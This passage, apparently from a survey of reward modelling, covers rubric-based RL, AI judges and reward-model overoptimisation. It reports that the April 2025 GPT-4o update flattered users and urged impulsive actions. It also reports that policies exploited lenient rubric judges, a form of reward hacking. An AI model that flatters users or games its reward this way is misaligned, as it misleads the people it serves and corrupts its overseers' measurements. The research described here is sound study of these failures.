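The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving further from the starting policy brings no benefit, and the safe distance grows only with the logarithm of M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) from 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much data allows about 40% more gain in the simplest version of the formula. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the √(ln M) curve explained 99% of the variation in peak scores for the smallest proxy, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with real people to future work.

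As with some of the robot models, a judge that scores better on a fixed test can give a worse reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to pick the better of two stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others just named the winner. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model at every size tested. But when the judges supplied the reward for training story-writing policies, those that just named the winner led to a higher peak rating from the gold model in seven of eight matched comparisons.

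One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below a policy whose judge had received no special training (542). The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The gold model picked winners without reasoning, which may have favoured judges that also don't reason, and a smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

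### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In these experiments the gold model's labels are correct by definition, but real feedback can be wrong about what is good for the person giving it. ChatGPT's users encountered a case of this in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

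The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI attributed this only partly to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

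Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings and users' preferences between answers, so they were likely to miss the same problems as the new reward. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

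The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is hard to quantify.

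### Rubrics: a list of criteria for each question

A thumbs-up doesn't indicate what was good about an answer. A rubric does, because it lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain and how much each item counts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists as the reward for RL. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

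where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is its weight. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake got 0.9.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table uses four of the question's criteria and two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why but doesn't show the calculation.

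| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units in four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Notes that the test result means severe acidosis | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **1.3 / 3 = 0.43** | **1.7 / 3 = 0.57** |

B scores only slightly higher, even though the other answer recommends five times the safe dose. A designer could widen the gap by giving the dose criterion more weight or adding a separate criterion that penalizes overdoses.

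Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the judge had rated training answers without guidance, 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric based on the reference answer. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well than using rubrics specific to each question. Removing the importance labels did no harm in a separate test (38.8% without, 37.2% with), so the exact weights may matter less than the choice of criteria.

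GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge during training and also graded the main tests. Some of the gain could therefore come from answers that fit this model's grading biases.

Rubrics can also supplement a reward from an exact check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining the two did better than either alone.

### A hand-written list with a learned reader

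A rubric has the same form as the reward for hunting a cow. Its writer lists what counts and gives each item a number, and the score is the sum. Anyone can read the list and find a fault by arithmetic, as with the 0.43 for an overdose. But the cow reward uses measurements from the simulator, while a rubric relies on a language model, which may misjudge the answer. Large collections of rubrics are also only loosely "hand-written". GPT-4o wrote all of the medical set's criteria, about 155,000 of them, and nobody is likely to check them one by one.

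A rubric-based reward can fail because the judge misreads an answer or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

To find misreadings, researchers calculated what share of the criteria a policy had newly satisfied, according to its training judge, were rejected by all three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied what the criterion required, or only contained a passage on roughly the right topic.

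A stronger judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out important qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against its answers from before training. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers had become more complete (up 1.07) but less accurate (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and far less concise (down 2.91).

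The probable reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' total weight rewarded an answer for including something, while under 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The evidence is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing the explanation by adding more negative criteria.

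Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had described. On HealthBench's hard medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. To counter this, they ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the same trick doesn't earn a reward every time. Late in training, ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

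This only partly fixes the problem. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. Stopping training at the peak would have preserved more quality, but that requires knowing when the peak has come. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They take the answers the policy gives when it can see the rubric and measure how likely it is to write them without seeing the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the stronger judges' score. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

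### AI feedback in place of raters

Using AI judges in place of human raters goes back at least to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic in which one fixed set of principles guided the feedback on every answer. The main attraction of AI judges is their lower cost. Yang and colleagues list prices of $0.15 per million tokens (word-pieces) read and $0.60 per million written for GPT-4o-mini, and $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, their stronger judge. Suppose a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each answer, and a person needs five minutes to grade one. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of about 20,000 medical questions, so one pass through the questions produces about 320,000 answers to grade.

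| Grader | Cost per answer | Cost of 320,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.0006 | $192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.0135 | $4,320 |
| Person at $31 an hour | $2.58 | $827,000 |
| Expert at $86 an hour | $7.17 | $2.3 million |

Paying people to grade every answer would be too expensive, so InstructGPT's raters judged a sample and the reward model scored the rest. An AI judge can grade every answer, including the strange ones that appear late in training.

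Judges vary widely in quality. The table shows Mahmoud and colleagues' figures for how often each of four models agreed with the majority of the three reference models on whether an answer met a criterion, and how often it wrongly gave credit.

| Judge | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science | Wrong credit: medical | Wrong credit: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
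| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

The weaker judges mostly err by giving too much credit, which is more harmful in a reward than giving too little. GPT-4o-mini makes this mistake on a fifth of the science criteria, and the policies trained with it learned to exploit that. Using a cheaper judge can therefore lower quality considerably.

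Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the reference models with medical and science experts. The models' F1 scores, averaged over met and unmet criteria, were between 79 and 81 out of 100, about as high as the agreement between human experts in earlier studies. This supports using strong models to check single criteria. It is weaker support for letting them judge whole answers, because in that task the same models reversed their preference depending on whether they had the rubric.

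AI models can also write the rubrics. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, rubrics written by a model with access to a reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by people. Without reference answers, the model's rubrics led to a score of 32.0%. Physicians wrote both the human rubrics and the test's criteria, so the comparison didn't favour the AI-written rubrics.
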